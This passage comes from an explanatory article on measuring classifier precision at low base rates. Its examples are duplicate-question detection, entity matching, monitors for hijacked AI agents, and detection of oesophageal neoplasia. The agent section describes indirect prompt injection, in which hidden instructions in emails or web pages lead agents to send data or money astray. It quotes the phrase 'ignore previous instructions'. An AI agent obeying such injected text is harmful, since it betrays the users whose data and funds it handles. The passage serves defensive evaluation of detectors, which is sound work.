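| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Random negatives, 38% duplicates | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Active learning with CosineBERT, 38% duplicates | 8.9% | 32.5% |

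The first column is the best evidence that the choice of negatives matters. Replacing Quora's negatives with random ones raised average precision from 2.4% to 16.4%, even though both versions of the data are roughly balanced and take their duplicates from the same pool.

It also shows that harder negatives are not always better. Ordinary BERT did best with random negatives and worst with the most similar pairs. Mussmann and colleagues suggest that CosineBERT's structure helps it handle unrelated questions. If so, its labelled negatives can be hard pairs, while ordinary BERT needs easy ones as well, so the best choice of negatives may depend on the model.

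The evidence about class balance in training is less direct, because no experiment changed only the ratio. The best Quora training set had 38% duplicates, while the test set had about 0.0005%, so a roughly balanced training set clearly did not prevent a good ranking. This agrees with Williams's argument that the training ratio mainly moves the threshold. WikiQA adds little evidence, because only 4.5% of its actively chosen pairs were positive, slightly less than in the original data.

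The usual correction for the class ratio would not make the probabilities reliable here, because active learning deliberately chooses unusual negatives.

### Choosing pairs with current models

Active learning also helped in entity resolution, the task of matching records that describe the same thing. *ALER* (Karapiperis, Bozanis and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertain pairs with those the model most confidently calls matches, in order to correct its confident mistakes. On Abt-Buy, which contains the product catalogues of two retailers, this gave an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for uncertain pairs alone and 0.42 for random ones. Mussmann and colleagues had tested the two kinds of pair separately on Quora and found them almost equally good. The random pairs in *ALER* came from a list of similar candidates, so its result does not contradict ordinary BERT's success with random negatives drawn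 from all pairs.

A language model can also replace the human annotators. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 label the pairs on which several small classifiers disagreed most, then added 20% random pairs from the candidate list. Classifiers trained on these labels had an average F1 of 0.937, compared with 0.916 for human labels. The higher average depends on one of the six tests, where F1 was 0.979 with the model's labels and 0.839 with human labels. Human labels did better in four of the other five tests, mostly by very little.

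In document retrieval, the main danger with hard negatives seems to be wrong labels. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find relevant passages that training sets had labelled irrelevant. Correcting the labels improved two retrieval models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on a standard benchmark. The Quora check points to the same problem. Label errors make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves, and about two thirds of the actively trained model's nearby "false positives" were real duplicates.

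### Test sets are still far from all pairs

Abt-Buy has 1,081 products in one catalogue and 1,092 in the other, which makes about 1.18 million possible pairs. Roughly one in 1,080 is a match. In the version used in *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025), 11% of pairs are matches, and the share across the paper's six benchmarks ranges from 9% to 22%. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) uses 2,194 pairs from Abt-Buy, half of them matches and half random non-matches.

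Even a perfect score on that last set would leave the model's precision in real use very uncertain. Finding no false positives among 1,097 random negatives is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.27%. At that rate, a model that found every match would have a precision of 25% over all pairs.

Some benchmarks overrepresent matches even more. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for matching records of sanctioned people and companies, 76.9% of the pairs are matches and F1 is the main measure. Calling every pair a match would give an F1 of 0.87.

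Testing every pair with a large language model is still expensive. At a hundredth of a cent per pair, the Quora test would cost $850,000. In *Featurized-Decomposition Join*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) filter the pairs with simple comparisons, such as whether two police reports have similar dates, and send only the remaining pairs to the language model. They guarantee, with a 10% risk of failure, that the result includes at least 90% of the matches the language model would have found. But before setting the filter, they label enough pairs to obtain 250 matches, which would take almost 50 million labels in a random sample at Quora's base rate.

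Any such filter can also discard matches before they reach the classifier. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) describes a search for related companies among 6.5 billion pairs. Keeping only pairs whose records share words reduced these to 1.5 million but lost 31% of the true links, so even a classifier that recognised every remaining match would have a recall of only 69%.

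A tiny false positive rate is still the hardest figure to measure. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could match online profiles belonging to the same person. As the number of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%, although every profile in that test had a match.

Lermen and colleagues also estimate, from a different test, that recall would be at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. That precision would allow at most about one false match per million profiles without a match, and their test had only 5,000 such profiles. Finding no false matches among 5,000 profiles is consistent with a false-match rate of up to 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. They acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches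 are rare.

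## Hijacked AI agents: estimating precision at attack rates the test set does not have

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client, a payment service or a web browser. The model reads whatever the tools return, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page and get the agent to send data or money to the wrong place. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so several research groups have built detectors that look for signs of a hijack in the record of an agent's tool calls.

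Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, and about 80% of its alarms on this test set were correct. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates. They calculated the lower figure from the true and false positive rates instead of building a test set with 2% attacks. This method uses all the data, but its result depends heavily on which sessions serve as negatives.

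### Two intrusions a day

Security researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson described it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), an extended version of a 1999 conference paper. The paper's example is a hypothetical small computer site that produces a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records are related to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

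At that base rate, a detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000 has a precision of only 2%. Reducing the false positive rate to one in 100,000 raises precision to 67%. If the detector then catches only 70% of the intrusions, precision is still 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit what an intrusion detector can do.

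Axelsson wanted at least half of the alarms to be correct and considered even this lenient. Studies in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device with that many false alarms. Several of the published detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than one in 100,000, though the best came close to that rate.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one item. Abbasi and colleagues count sessions. If every session has 20 tool calls and each hijack affects just one, an attack rate of 2% among sessions is 0.1% among calls.

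### Eleven evaluations with a fixed share of attacks

Abbasi and colleagues found eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' records, published up to September 2026, though they followed no formal search protocol and may have missed some. In the eight whose test sets mixed the two classes in a known ratio, attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the items. None of the eleven varied that share, and only four reported a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUROC.

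On the test set with 86.3% attacks, a detector that flagged every item would have a precision of 86.3% and an F1 of 0.93.

### From one test set to any attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues took their sessions from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions that a language model generated for email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The 825 negatives in the test set are 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 hard negatives. Another 225 sessions contain failed attacks, which the researchers scored separately.

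They compared several detectors:

- The behaviour model is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs.
- The combined model adds how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the calls in order.
- The content model is a logistic regression on the words of the whole record, including the attacker's text.
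- AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, shows a language model what the user asked for and what the agent has done up to that point. The language model then judges whether the newest action serves some other goal. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, without training it on the benchmark.

The trained models used the threshold that flagged 80% of the hijacked training sessions. The monitor used the rule it was released with, which flags a session if the language model flags at least one action.

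On the test set, the combined model had a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. At a 2% attack rate, 1,000 sessions would include 20 hijacks. The model would raise about 15 correct alarms (20 × 0.771) and 188 false ones (980 × 0.192), for a precision of 0.076. The table also gives precision for the other detectors. The figures at 2% are from Abbasi and colleagues, and those at other attack rates are calculated the same way from the published recall and false positive rates.

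| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on test set (50% attacks) | Precision at 10% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.795 | 0.284 | 74% | 24% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| **Combined model** | 0.771 | 0.192 | 80% | 31% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Sequence model | 0.682 | 0.045 | 94% | 63% | 23.8% | 13% |
| Monitor with Llama | 0.847 | 0.221 | 79% | 30% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
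| Monitor with Claude | 0.874 | 0.313 | 74% | 24% | 5.4% | 2.7% |

The sequence model would save an analyst the most work. At a 2% attack rate, it would raise 58 alarms per 1,000 sessions and find about 14 of the 20 hijacks. The monitor with Claude would find about 17 but would raise 324 alarms.

The monitor's rule probably explains many of its false alarms. If the language model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless actions, independently of each other, the rule would flag 18% of harmless sessions with ten actions.

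### Average precision at a chosen base rate

These precision figures apply to one threshold. To compare whole rankings at a low attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues use a version of average precision from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*. It replaces ordinary precision at every threshold with

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + w × FP)

where w is the ratio of negatives to positives at the chosen base rate, divided by the same ratio in the test set. For a 2% attack rate and this test set, w is 49 ÷ (825 / 831), or 49.4. Each false alarm therefore counts about 49 times.

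Suppose a detector ranks four positive and four negative items in the order + + − + − − + −, from highest score to lowest. On this balanced set, precision is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.57 at the four positives, so average precision is 0.83. At a base rate of 2%, each negative has a weight w of 49, the four values become 1, 1, 0.058 and 0.026, and the average falls to 0.52. The first two positives keep a precision of 1 at any base rate because no negative ranks above them, so the result depends heavily on the few highest-scored negatives.

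| Detector | AUROC | Average precision at 10% | At 2% (95% interval) | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Monitor with Claude | 0.817 | 0.287 | 0.072 (0.062–0.100) | 0.038 |
| Monitor with Llama | 0.856 | 0.338 | 0.089 (0.075–0.117) | 0.048 |
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.403 | 0.152 (0.119–0.231) | 0.098 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.523 | 0.232 (0.183–0.330) | 0.156 |
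| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.699 | 0.382 (0.282–0.537) | 0.265 |

The monitor with Llama has a higher AUROC than the behaviour model but a much lower average precision at a 2% attack rate, so it must give some harmless sessions very high scores. AUROC counts a mistake at the top of the ranking the same as one further down, but an analyst who reads only the highest-scored sessions would see only the mistakes at the top.

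Researchers disagree about which base rate to choose. *Mind your prevalence!* recommends 50% as a common reference for comparing models. Siblini and colleagues prefer a rate close to the real one. They ranked 30 models by different measures on four data sets with fewer than 1% positives. Rankings by average precision adjusted to 50% were closer to the AUROC rankings than to those by ordinary average precision, so the adjustment had removed much of the reason for using average precision.

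Siblini and colleagues' advice seems better for choosing a detector to deploy, because a reference rate of 50% makes false alarms look far less common than they will be. If the real rate is uncertain, they suggest using the lowest expected rate to see the worst case.

### Discarding items or reweighting them

Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust the scores or change the test set. Kan and colleagues insist that the share of malware in a test set must match its estimated real share. In 2018, Brabec and Machlica similarly wanted test sets to resemble the real distribution, "ideally without any sampling at all", but they offered a correction formula for cases where this was impossible.

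By 2020, the same two researchers and their co-authors had moved further towards correction. Brabec and colleagues argued that a test set should measure the true and false positive rates as accurately as possible, and that discarding items to match a ratio makes those measurements less accurate.

Brabec and colleagues demonstrated the drawback of discarding negatives with an image classifier that looked for agamas, a kind of lizard. Agamas made up 0.1% of the images. To estimate precision at a base rate of 1%, they could apply the formula to the whole set or discard random negatives until 5,000 images remained. They repeated the second method 30 times, and the resulting precision-recall curves differed considerably even though only the negatives they kept had changed.

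Discarding at random gives the right answer on average. Siblini and colleagues tested it on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. They averaged the results of 1,000 random draws and got almost the same average precision as with their formula. The formula is therefore faster than repeated discarding, and it avoids the noise of a single draw.

An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues discarded hijacked sessions to reach each attack rate. At a 2% attack rate, its interval for the combined model was 2.46 times as wide as the interval with weighting. With 825 negatives, that rate allows only 17 hijacked sessions, so the earlier version used about 2% of the available attacks.

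By a rough calculation, the standard error of the combined model's recall is about 2% of the recall with all 831 hijacked sessions, and would be about 13% with 17. The standard error of the false positive rate is about 7% of that rate in both cases, because both methods keep all the negatives. With the full test set, most of the uncertainty in precision therefore comes from the negatives.

The choice between reweighting and discarding examples matters less on large test sets. Kan and colleagues had roughly 181,000 harmless apps, so discarding some of them would add little noise. Reweighting is most useful on small sets like the one from AgentDrift.

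Collecting a random sample from real use, as Tonneau and colleagues did with tweets, is a sound way to match the real ratio because it also captures the right mix of harmless items. The case for matching the ratio by throwing away labelled items is much less convincing.

### Which harmless sessions?

The combined model wrongly flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is therefore 11.7% if all the negatives are ordinary and 3.9% if they are all hard. The reported 7.6% is for a test set in which 27% of the negatives are hard. With that mix, the attack rate would have to fall from 3.2% to 1% to lower precision from 11.7% to 3.9%.

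Over the range of attack rates that Abbasi and colleagues consider, precision depends more on the attack rate than on the mix of negatives. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% with the mix unchanged multiplies the combined model's precision by eight, while changing the mix from all hard to all ordinary negatives triples it. Their conclusion that precision depends as much on the mix as on the attack rate is therefore a little too strong. Still, a security team can calculate precision for several attack rates, but will have more trouble estimating what share of its sessions would count as hard negatives by the benchmark's standards.

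Switching to a second benchmark, AgentDojo, changed precision even more. It provides recorded runs of agents on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, of which Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless ones. With Claude, the monitor caught 88% of the hijacks, about the same as on AgentDrift, but its false positive rate was 3.8% instead of 31.3%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. With Llama, the difference was smaller, at 9.6% on AgentDojo and 7.3% on AgentDrift.

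The choice of AgentDojo runs may also have affected these figures. Abbasi and colleagues left out runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 38% of the harmless runs but only 3% of the hijacked ones. The monitor has fewer chances to raise a false alarm in such short runs, so including them would probably lower its false positive rate.

Detectors that read a single piece of text have the same weakness. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a fine-tuned language model had an F1 of 0.988 at recognising prompt injections. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless inputs, but 38% of harmless inputs that resembled attacks, such as a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking. If 1% of inputs were injections and all the harmless ones were ordinary, its precision would be 43%. If one in 20 harmless inputs resembled attacks, precision would fall to about 24%.

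### How rare are hijacks?

Abbasi and colleagues assume that between 1% and 10% of sessions contain a successful hijack. They had no measured rate to use, and they chose the lower limit because of the size of their test set.

Researchers have at least measured how common injections are on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Many of the injections tried to disrupt automated readers, for instance by telling them to return random numbers. When tested, 13 language models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time.

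Suppose an agent reads 20 random pages per session and follows 8% of the injections it encounters. About one session in 78,000 would then be hijacked, close to Axelsson's 2 in 100,000. At that rate, about one in 19,000 of the combined model's alarms would be correct.

This estimate is very rough and could easily be too low, because agents do not read pages at random, attackers can target the sites and inboxes that agents use, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. Still, it suggests that 1% may be far too high for an agent that browses ordinary pages.

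Researchers can avoid assuming an attack rate by fixing the false positive rate instead. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports the recall of injection detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector that screens every tool output screens mostly harmless ones. But 1% may not be low enough. With a recall of 80%, precision would be 62% at an attack rate of 2%, but only 7% at 0.1%. Measuring lower false positive rates takes more data than many test sets have. One set in that study has 339 harmless outputs, so a false positive rate of 1% means about three false alarms.

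### How many negatives a claim needs

The content model caught 76% of the hijacks and raised no false alarms on the 825 negatives. Its measured precision is therefore 100% at every attack rate, but its true false positive rate may be above zero.

If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3 / f. With 95% confidence, then, finding no false alarms among 825 negatives rules out only rates above 3 / 825, or 0.36%. Abbasi and colleagues use a slightly stricter standard, which gives 0.45%. They calculate that the content model's precision could be as low as 77% at a 2% attack rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, it could be as low as about 15%.

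The same reasoning gives the number of negatives needed to support a claim. For a precision of at least P at base rate π and with recall r, the false positive rate can be at most

f = r × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − P) / P]

so a detector with no false alarms needs about 3 / f negatives to support the claim.

Most detectors do raise false alarms, so the aim is to measure the false positive rate accurately. With k false alarms, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 / √k of the measured rate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 false alarms. If only the false positive rate is uncertain, by 20% either way, a formula from Brabec and colleagues gives an interval for precision at most about 10 percentage points wide. The table applies both calculations to a detector with a recall of 0.80.

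| Attack rate | False positive rate that gives 50% precision | Negatives needed, with no false alarms, to show at least 50% precision | The same for at least 90% precision | Negatives needed to measure a precision of 50% to within about 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 180 | 1,700 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 0.81% | 370 | 3,300 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.080% | 3,700 | 34,000 | 120,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0080% | 37,000 | 340,000 | 1.2 million |

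The number of false alarms also helps explain the width of the reported intervals. The combined model had 158 false alarms, and the interval for its precision at a 2% attack rate is 6.7% to 8.8%. The sequence model had about 37, with an interval of 18% to 33%, though differences between its training runs also widen it. The monitor with Claude had about 15 on AgentDojo, with an interval of 20% to 59%.

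More negatives from AgentDrift would not make the content model's result more useful, because that model learned how the benchmark's generator writes. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, the content model had an AUROC of 0.520 and flagged nothing.

An organisation that already runs agents can get better negatives from its own logs. It can label a random sample of a detector's alarms, as Shang and colleagues did with email, and measure precision without assuming an attack rate or a mix of harmless sessions. If the true precision were 7.6%, labelling 500 alarms would give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The organisation would still need staged attacks to estimate recall, because at an attack rate of 0.1% only about one in 3,500 sessions that the combined model doesn't flag would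 be a missed hijack.

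## Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus: testing when disease is rare and its rate varies

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that follows years of acid reflux. It raises the risk of cancer, so doctors regularly inspect the lining through an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera. They look for early neoplasia, abnormal growth that they can still remove through the endoscope. Well under 1% of patients develop cancer in a given year, and people who search for something rare are more likely to overlook it. Several research groups have therefore trained programs to flag suspicious images.

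The RARE25 challenge, held in 2025, compared eleven such programs. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report that the winner had an AUROC of 0.920. However, when it caught 90% of the neoplasia, only 3.5% of its alarms were correct, assuming one image with neoplasia for every 100 without. The real ratio probably differs between clinics.

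### A test set with 12% neoplasia, scored at 1%

| Images | Without neoplasia | With neoplasia | Share with neoplasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (public) | 2,937 | 158 | 5.1% |
| Validation set (hidden) | 1,040 | 103 | 9.0% |
| Test set (hidden) | 23,176 | 3,232 | 12.2% |
| Test set as resampled for scoring | 23,176 | about 232 | 1.0% |

The training images came from two Dutch hospitals and the hidden images from twelve centres. Jaspers and colleagues describe the hidden sets as reflecting the low rate expected in surveillance, but 12.2% is far above the rate they expect. They reached 100:1 only by resampling. In each of 1,000 rounds, they kept all the normal images and randomly drew about 232 images with neoplasia. A program's final score was its median over the rounds.

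There is little evidence for the 100:1 ratio. The yearly cancer risk of less than 1% is measured per patient, but the share of images that show neoplasia also depends on how many pictures doctors take of each patient.

The resampling also wastes data, as did discarding hijacked sessions in the earlier example. With 232 positives, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the organisers had weighted all 3,232 positives instead, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points.

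The main score was precision at 90% recall, which suits a task where missing a cancer is serious. The organisers also reported AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates. All three depend only on how a program ranks the images. The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, adjusted its final probabilities for the expected 100:1 ratio, but this could not have changed its score. The challenge used the test labels to find the threshold for 90% recall. A clinic would benefit from the adjustment because it has to choose a threshold before it knows which patients have neoplasia.

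### 28 false alarms for each true finding

On the full test set, the winner's precision at 90% recall was 32.0%, or about two false alarms for each true finding. At 100 normal images for each image with neoplasia, its precision was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each true finding. Out of 10,000 normal images and 100 with neoplasia, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 2,480, a false positive rate of 25%.

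The fall in precision is almost entirely an arithmetic effect of the class ratio, since both figures come from the same images. The results on the full test set imply a false positive rate of 27%, which would give a precision of 3.3% at 100:1. For half of the alarms to be correct at that ratio, the program could wrongly flag at most 0.9% of normal images.

A doctor sees many images in one examination. If false alarms occurred independently, ten normal images would produce at least one false alarm 94% of the time. Images of the same patient resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower, but alarms would still be routine in healthy patients.

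The weaker programs did little better than chance. On the full test set, the winner's precision was 52% higher than the fifth-ranked program's, and the fifth's was 50% higher than the tenth's. The tenth therefore had a precision of about 14%, compared with 12% for flagging images at random. To catch 90% of the neoplasia, it must have flagged about three quarters of the normal images.

### Scoring for more than one disease rate

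A program with 90% recall and a 25% false positive rate raises about 5 false alarms per true finding if one image in 20 shows neoplasia, 28 if one in 100 does, and 83 if one in 300 does. A hospital that receives referrals of suspicious cases could easily have a much higher rate of neoplasia than a clinic that does routine checks.

Even large data sets may not establish how common a condition is. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) combined a German and a Chinese collection of heart recordings to detect a rare pattern caused by an extra electrical pathway in the heart. The pattern appeared in 0.32% of the German recordings and 0.16% of the Chinese ones. Altman suggests that the hospitals may have labelled recordings differently or received different kinds of patients.

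Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, compare several ways to score a medical classifier when the rate can change. The simplest are ordinary accuracy, which applies only to places with the test set's disease rate, and balanced accuracy. Both keep the threshold fixed, although a clinic that knows its disease rate can adjust it. Flores and colleagues therefore define a "prior-adjusted maximum accuracy", which moves the threshold with the rate. Let π be the disease rate in use, and TPR(t) and TNR(t) the true positive and true negative rates at threshold t. If the model's probabilities are first corrected to a balanced set, the threshold is 1 − π, as explained earlier, so

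adjusted accuracy = π × TPR(1 − π) + (1 − π) × TNR(1 − π)

Despite its name, this is the maximum only if the probabilities are calibrated. With poorly calibrated probabilities, another threshold could do better.

Accuracy also treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. For syphilis, Flores and colleagues suggest that an unnecessary treatment costs about a thirtieth as much as a missed case. Their version of net benefit, a score that allows for such differences, is

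net benefit = π × TPR + w × (1 − π) × TNR

where w is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. With w = 1/30, the best rule is to treat anyone whose probability of disease, corrected for the local rate, is above 1/31, or about 3.2%.

### Two detectors that change places

Suppose detector A has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.75, close to those of the RARE25 winner. Detector B flags fewer images, with rates of 0.60 and 0.95. The table gives each detector's accuracy and its weighted error total per 10,000 images, counting each missed case as 1 and each false alarm as 1/30. The detector with the lower total has the higher net benefit.

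| | Disease rate 1% | Disease rate 5% | Disease rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 75.2% | 75.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of B | 94.7% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Cost of A | 93 | 129 | 542 |
| Cost of B | 57 | 216 | 2,008 |

B is more accurate at any disease rate below 40%, but A is the better choice at any rate above 2.2% because misses count for more than false alarms. B is therefore better for a clinic with a rate of 1%, and A for one with a rate of 5%. If a miss counted 100 times as much as a false alarm, A would be better at 1% too.

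To cover clinics with different disease rates, Flores and colleagues average net benefit over a range of rates. They spread the weight evenly over the log odds of the rate, because rates can differ tenfold or more. If the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, for example, about half of the weight falls below one in 1,000.

The average is easy to calculate because each image has a single disease rate, π*, at which its label switches from negative to positive. Its odds are w divided by the odds of the model's balanced probability. If w is 1/30 and the model gives an image a balanced probability of 0.25 (odds of 1:3), the odds of π* are 1:10. Clinics with a disease rate above 9.1% would flag this image, and the others would not. Over the whole range, an image contributes

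ln[(1 − π*) / (1 − b)] if it shows disease

w × ln(π* / a) if it does not

where any π* outside the range moves to the nearer limit. Taking the mean for each class, adding the two and dividing by the width of the range in log odds gives the average net benefit.

If a detector's labels stay fixed, as they do for A and B, this average equals its net benefit at one intermediate rate. For a range of 0.5% to 5%, that rate is 2.0%, and B has a slightly higher average than A. For 1% to 10%, it is 4.0%, and A has the higher average. The choice of range can therefore change which detector comes out ahead, and the one with the higher average can still be the wrong choice for some of the clinics.

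### Balanced, realistic or a range?

Flores and colleagues call balancing the simplest way to make accuracy more neutral. A balanced test set gives both classes equal weight and makes results from places with different disease rates easier to compare. But at a disease rate of 1%, choosing a detector by balanced accuracy means treating one missed case as being as bad as 99 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable for an early cancer, but it should be a deliberate choice.

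A realistic test is most useful for a single clinic, because it shows how many false alarms its staff would have to deal with. Testing over a range of disease rates suits a developer who sells to many clinics, provided experts can set sensible limits. It also requires a cost ratio, and Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas become hard to interpret when that ratio is also uncertain. If recall and the false positive rate are fixed, a developer could publish both and let each clinic calculate its own precision and costs.

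### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall summaries

AUROC can also be seen as an average over class ratios. Flores and colleagues show that a calibrated model's AUROC equals its adjusted accuracy averaged over a set of disease rates. (Their published formula has an extra factor of ½, which would give a perfect model an AUROC of 0.5 instead of 1.) But those rates come from the model's scores, so they differ between models and aren't chosen to match the rates in real clinics.

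Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer it. They express both measures as averages over the positive items, where t is the score of a positive item and FPR(t) the false positive rate at that threshold:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t]

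Few items score above a threshold t near the top of the ranking, so AUPRC gives much more weight to false positives there. Suppose two of 200 images show disease and a model ranks them 2nd and 51st, each just below a healthy image. Swapping either one with the healthy image above it raises AUROC by 0.0025. Average precision rises by 0.25 for the first swap but only 0.0004 for the second.

The better measure therefore depends on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list will be used, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where the aim is to miss few cases, and for comparing models with no particular use in mind.

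They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with more positives. In a simulation with disease rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the second. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups about equally. Evidence from four real data sets was weaker, with mixed results where groups had similar rates, though the bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in rates. Their proof of such a bias also assumes that scores are perfectly calibrated in the low-rate group and that the rate there approaches zero.

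McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

No one seems to have directly rebutted the theorems, but the older objections to AUROC persist. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive because a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. The RARE25 winner, for example, had an AUROC of 0.920 and 28 false alarms per finding. McDermott and colleagues accept that AUROC can communicate performance poorly, but reply that a high value does not make it worse for comparing models. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since AUPRC is lower only because it measures something else.

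A better argument for AUPRC is that users often look only at the top of a list. Altman chose average precision as the main score for this reason and also reported AUROC. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on predicting missing connections in networks, also puts AUPRC first. It does so after finding that the two measures often ranked methods differently on imbalanced test sets, but that disagreement does not show which ranking is more useful.

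*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures for users who must limit the share of false alarms. It instead measures the recall a model can achieve within that limit. AUPRC results can also depend on the software used to calculate them. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* tested ten popular programs and found that they ranked classifiers differently.

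The RARE25 results fit McDermott and colleagues' account well. At 100:1, the winning program came first in about 60% of the resampling rounds on both AUROC and precision at 90% recall, but two other teams took first place on AUPRC in 98% of the rounds. On the full test set, the winner had the highest AUPRC too. Making neoplasia rarer increased the weight AUPRC gave to the few highest-scoring normal images, which matter little to a clinic that must catch 90% of neoplasia. For that clinic, AUROC was the better guide for choosing a program, though only precision indicated how many false alarms to expect.

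### Do the error rates stay the same between patient groups?

All these corrections for the disease rate assume prior shift. Flores and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many clinical settings. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat the true positive and true negative rates as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, though it notes exceptions.

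The exceptions are common. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that the true positive rate, the true negative rate or both varied significantly with the disease rate in 8 meta-analyses, 35% of those they examined. True negative rates tended to be lower where disease was more common, while true positive rates showed no consistent pattern. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) later analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and again found lower true negative rates where disease was more common, but they also found higher true positive rates.

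The likely cause is a difference in patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulate a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar for diabetes. When the whole population moves down the scale, fewer people have the disease, and those who do are more often just above the cut-off, where a test easily misses them. Healthy people are further below the cut-off and easier to identify as healthy. In the simulation, the true positive and true negative rates varied by up to about 30%.

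If Barrett's neoplasia follows this pattern, the same program would miss more cases in routine surveillance than in a test set with 12% neoplasia, but raise fewer false alarms. Suppose its recall fell from 90% to 80% and its false positive rate from 25% to 15%. At 100:1, it would raise 19 false alarms per case found instead of 28, but miss twice as many cases. Correcting only for the disease rate would then underestimate precision and overestimate recall.

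A test that instead compares clear cases with clearly healthy people makes both rates look too good, as in the hospital study of bacterial infection. In RARE25's published examples, all the programs caught the more advanced lesions, but most struggled with the subtle ones. If a program catches 95% of clear lesions and 60% of subtle ones, its recall is 90% when one lesion in seven is subtle, but 78% when half are.

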